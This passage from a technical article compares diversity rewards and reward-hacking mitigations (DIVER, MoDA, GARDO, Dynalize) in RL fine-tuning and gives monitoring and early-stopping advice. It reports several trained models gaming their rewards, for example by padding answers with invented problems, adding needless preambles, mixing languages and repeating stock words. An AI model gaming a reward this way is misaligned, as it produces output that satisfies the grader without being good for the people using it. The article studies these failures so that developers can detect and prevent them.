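Padding would raise DIVER's bonus too. Suppose a correct solution contains ten formulas, two of them unique, so d is 0.2. If the model then invents a second problem with ten new formulas, 12 of the 20 are unique and d rises to 0.6. The reward rises only from 1.02 to 1.06, whereas a product such as DARLING's would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, a far stronger incentive. DIVER's small bonus and its cap may therefore explain the lack of padding at least as well as the correct-only rule does. In the paper's experiments, changing λ had little effect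 on test scores, but none of them removed the cap.

The small weight λ doesn't limit the pressure when all eight answers are correct, because their rewards then differ only through d. GRPO subtracts the average reward and, in DIVER's version, divides by the spread, which cancels λ. If one answer has a d of 0.6 and the other seven have 0.4, its advantage is 2.65 whether λ is 0.1 or 0.001. The cap still works, because answers with a d above 0.65 get the same reward.

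The paper also presents DIVER's bonus as potential-based shaping, but the final potential equals the finished answer's diversity instead of returning to zero. The bonus therefore acts as an ordinary one, favouring some correct answers over others.

### A gate that moves with the prompt

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) directly compares sums with a gate. Its method, MoDA, assigns the model one of six numbered roles in the prompt, such as "You are role 3", without describing the role. It rewards each role's answer for how far it is from the nearest answer by the other five. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 from the original Qwen3-8B.

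A fixed quality threshold would be too strict for some prompts and too lax for others. MoDA's researchers therefore sampled five answers to each prompt from the original model, scored them with a reward model, and set

threshold = lowest score + α·(highest score − mean score)

where α is a constant. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3.5. In this example, an answer can earn the novelty bonus even if it is worse than the original model's average of 5.

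The next table shows average accuracy on seven tests of maths, knowledge and instruction-following, with and without a role in the prompt. Diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of answers to open-ended prompts, where 0 means identical and 1 means unrelated.

| Training reward | Accuracy without a role | Accuracy with a role | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
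| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA's gate, diversity weight 100 | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 10 ruined the answers with a sum, but even a weight of 100 was safe with the gate. The gate's lead over the best sum was much smaller, at 3.6 points of accuracy with a role and 0.05 in diversity, and a sum with a weight between 1 and 10 might have narrowed it.

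The roles also limited the damage, since the models trained on the heavier sums still answered normally when the prompt named no role. This separation isn't guaranteed. In OpenAI's models, mentions of goblins spread beyond the personality whose reward had encouraged them.

MoDA penalizes three known tricks: excessive length, switching language, and bad formatting or mentioning the role. The length penalty was too weak when the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B. The reward model scored long answers higher, so GLM-4-9B began adding needless preambles such as "As a model...". Its quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied answers to open-ended prompts, fell from 4.14 to about 2.7. Deleting the preambles raised the score only to 3.3, so they explain less than half of the drop. GLM-4-9B also mixed languages so often that the researchers had to raise the penalty for switching language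 at least a hundredfold.

Quality also fell in Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, where MoDA raised the diversity of answers on NoveltyBench from 0.26 to 0.80 but cut their quality from 4.90 to 3.39. With reasoning switched off, MoDA raised both. A gate is only as reliable as its reward model, and once an answer passes, training with a heavy diversity weight does little to improve it further.

### What a KL penalty does and doesn't protect

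A KL penalty discourages gibberish because the reference model rarely produces it, but the penalty doesn't measure quality. *GARDO* points out that when two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, the reward alone determines which one the optimal policy favours, even if the reward is wrong.

Fluent padding incurs only a small KL penalty for the same reason. Suppose the reference model invents a second problem after 1% of its correct answers, while the policy does so every time. If the policy writes the second problem just as the reference model would, only the decision to continue adds to the KL divergence, by log 100, or about 4.6. At a KL weight of 0.01, the weight used in *Forty Shades of Blue*, the penalty is 0.046. This is less than the 0.24 that unrelated endings added to each solution's diversity credit in the earlier example of two similar solutions.

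The penalty is also an average, so it does little to prevent rare failures. If a policy gave 1% probability to an output that the reference model produces once in a million tries, the divergence would rise by only about 0.08. Because the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model, it also preserves that model's faults along with its strengths.

A penalty strong enough to prevent reward hacking can slow learning. *GARDO* shows this by training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The general preference score in the table comes from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in the training.

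| Training for 2,000 steps | Task score | General preference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without its diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a KL penalty, the model learned the task but produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Applying the penalty to every image kept them attractive, and the task score was 13 points lower after the same number of steps.

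The first of GARDO's three changes is to apply the penalty to only about 10% of the images. Two other reward models score each batch, and the penalty falls on the images that rank much higher on the training reward than on the other two. An image with perfect lettering and an ugly background would be a typical case. This method catches an image that exploits the training reward only if the other reward models don't also overrate the image.

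GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy at least every 100 steps, so that an outdated reference doesn't hold back training. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go.

The third change is a multiplicative reward for diversity. GARDO multiplies an image's advantage by its distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive. If we applied this rule to the four answers above and checked only the final answer, it would leave the nonsense with an advantage of −0.64, whereas the product gave it a small positive reward. The padded answer would still come first, with 0.30 compared to 0.07 for the fresh one. If a judge read the whole text, the padded answer would fall below the group average and training would discourage it.

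The diversity term improved both variety and general preference. The selective penalty also left the model freer to learn new abilities. After training on pictures of one to nine objects, GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% with no KL penalty and 9% with a penalty of 0.04 on every image. But GARDO's general preference score was still lower than the original model's, so it reduced reward hacking without eliminating it.

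### Penalties written during training

Developers can penalise a trick only after somebody has noticed it. Song and Elgammal did this by hand when their generator found one cheap way after another to make a handbag unusual. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* automates the process with a method called Dynalize:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs and their reward scores.
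2. It looks for a fault that the reward model seems to favour and writes a description of it. At most one new description joins the list each time.
3. A smaller model checks every new output against the list and subtracts 0.5 for each fault it finds.
4. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled outputs trigger it any more.

The researchers tested Dynalize on replies to counselling clients and on short stories. Neither task used a novelty bonus, so the results concern reward hacking in general. The table shows scores on outside benchmarks, on a scale of 1 to 6 for counselling and 0 to 100 for stories.

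| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the training reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found that Dynalize had a similar or larger advantage in counselling.

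Many of the penalties would suit a system with a diversity reward, such as the story penalties for excessive length and for fake documents in the middle of the plot. But some of the penalties overlap. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern unrequested explanations of how a symptom or technique works, even though a separate check was supposed to remove duplicates. If several of these are on the list at once, a reply with one long explanation can lose 0.5 points for each.

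Fixing the reward model instead didn't work. The researchers retrained it on about 15,000 added pairs, each contrasting a clean reply with one that showed the known faults. The next policy exploited it anyway, mostly with different tricks. The reward model's accuracy on its own test set had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so a developer couldn't have used that figure to predict how easily a policy would exploit it.

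Like a human inspector, Dynalize can penalise only faults that appear in the outputs. A fault must also appear at least twice among 32 samples, so a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would almost certainly go unnoticed.

### What to monitor and when to stop

The most useful thing to monitor is a quality score that isn't used in training, measured regularly on held-out prompts. If the training reward rises while this score falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward. The total reward can hide the problem, so developers should also plot the quality reward and the novelty bonus separately. A bonus that rises while quality stays flat suggests padding or some other superficial variety.

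Answer length and the most common openings and words are easy to check. Checking length would have exposed DIVER's failed variants early, and counting openings and words would have revealed the overuse of "Okay" and "galactic". The model's written reasoning needs the same checks. In the story runs with the reward model alone, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

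A model can score high on diversity and still perform poorly. In the comparison of MoDA with other rewards, the three models with diversity scores above 0.95 gave answers to the same question that had almost nothing in common, and their accuracy with a role was below 11%. In the DIVER experiments, clip-higher scored above DIVER on all four diversity measures but solved fewer problems. Entropy needs monitoring for both sudden rises and steady falls. Single-answer accuracy and pass@k are both worth tracking because one can improve while the other gets worse.

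In the Dynalize experiments, early stopping would have prevented much of the damage from training on the reward model alone. Keeping that run's best checkpoint would have closed about three quarters of its final gap with Dynalize, in both counselling and stories. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint with one test should measure its quality with another.

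A workable rule is to save checkpoints regularly and stop training when the outside measure has fallen for several evaluations in a row by more than its usual variation. The developer can then return to the best checkpoint and read samples from before and after the decline. Restarting with the same reward would probably produce the same exploit, so the developer should first change the weight, the judge or the penalties.

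Some runs have no clear peak at which to stop. When GARDO trained its image generator to draw legible text, extending the run from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the text score from 0.92 to 0.96. Nearly every other measure fell slightly, including general preference (from 9.75 to 9.51) and diversity (from 21.60 to 21.03). Whether to stop at 600 steps depends on how much the developer values legible text over the other qualities, which is better decided before training starts.
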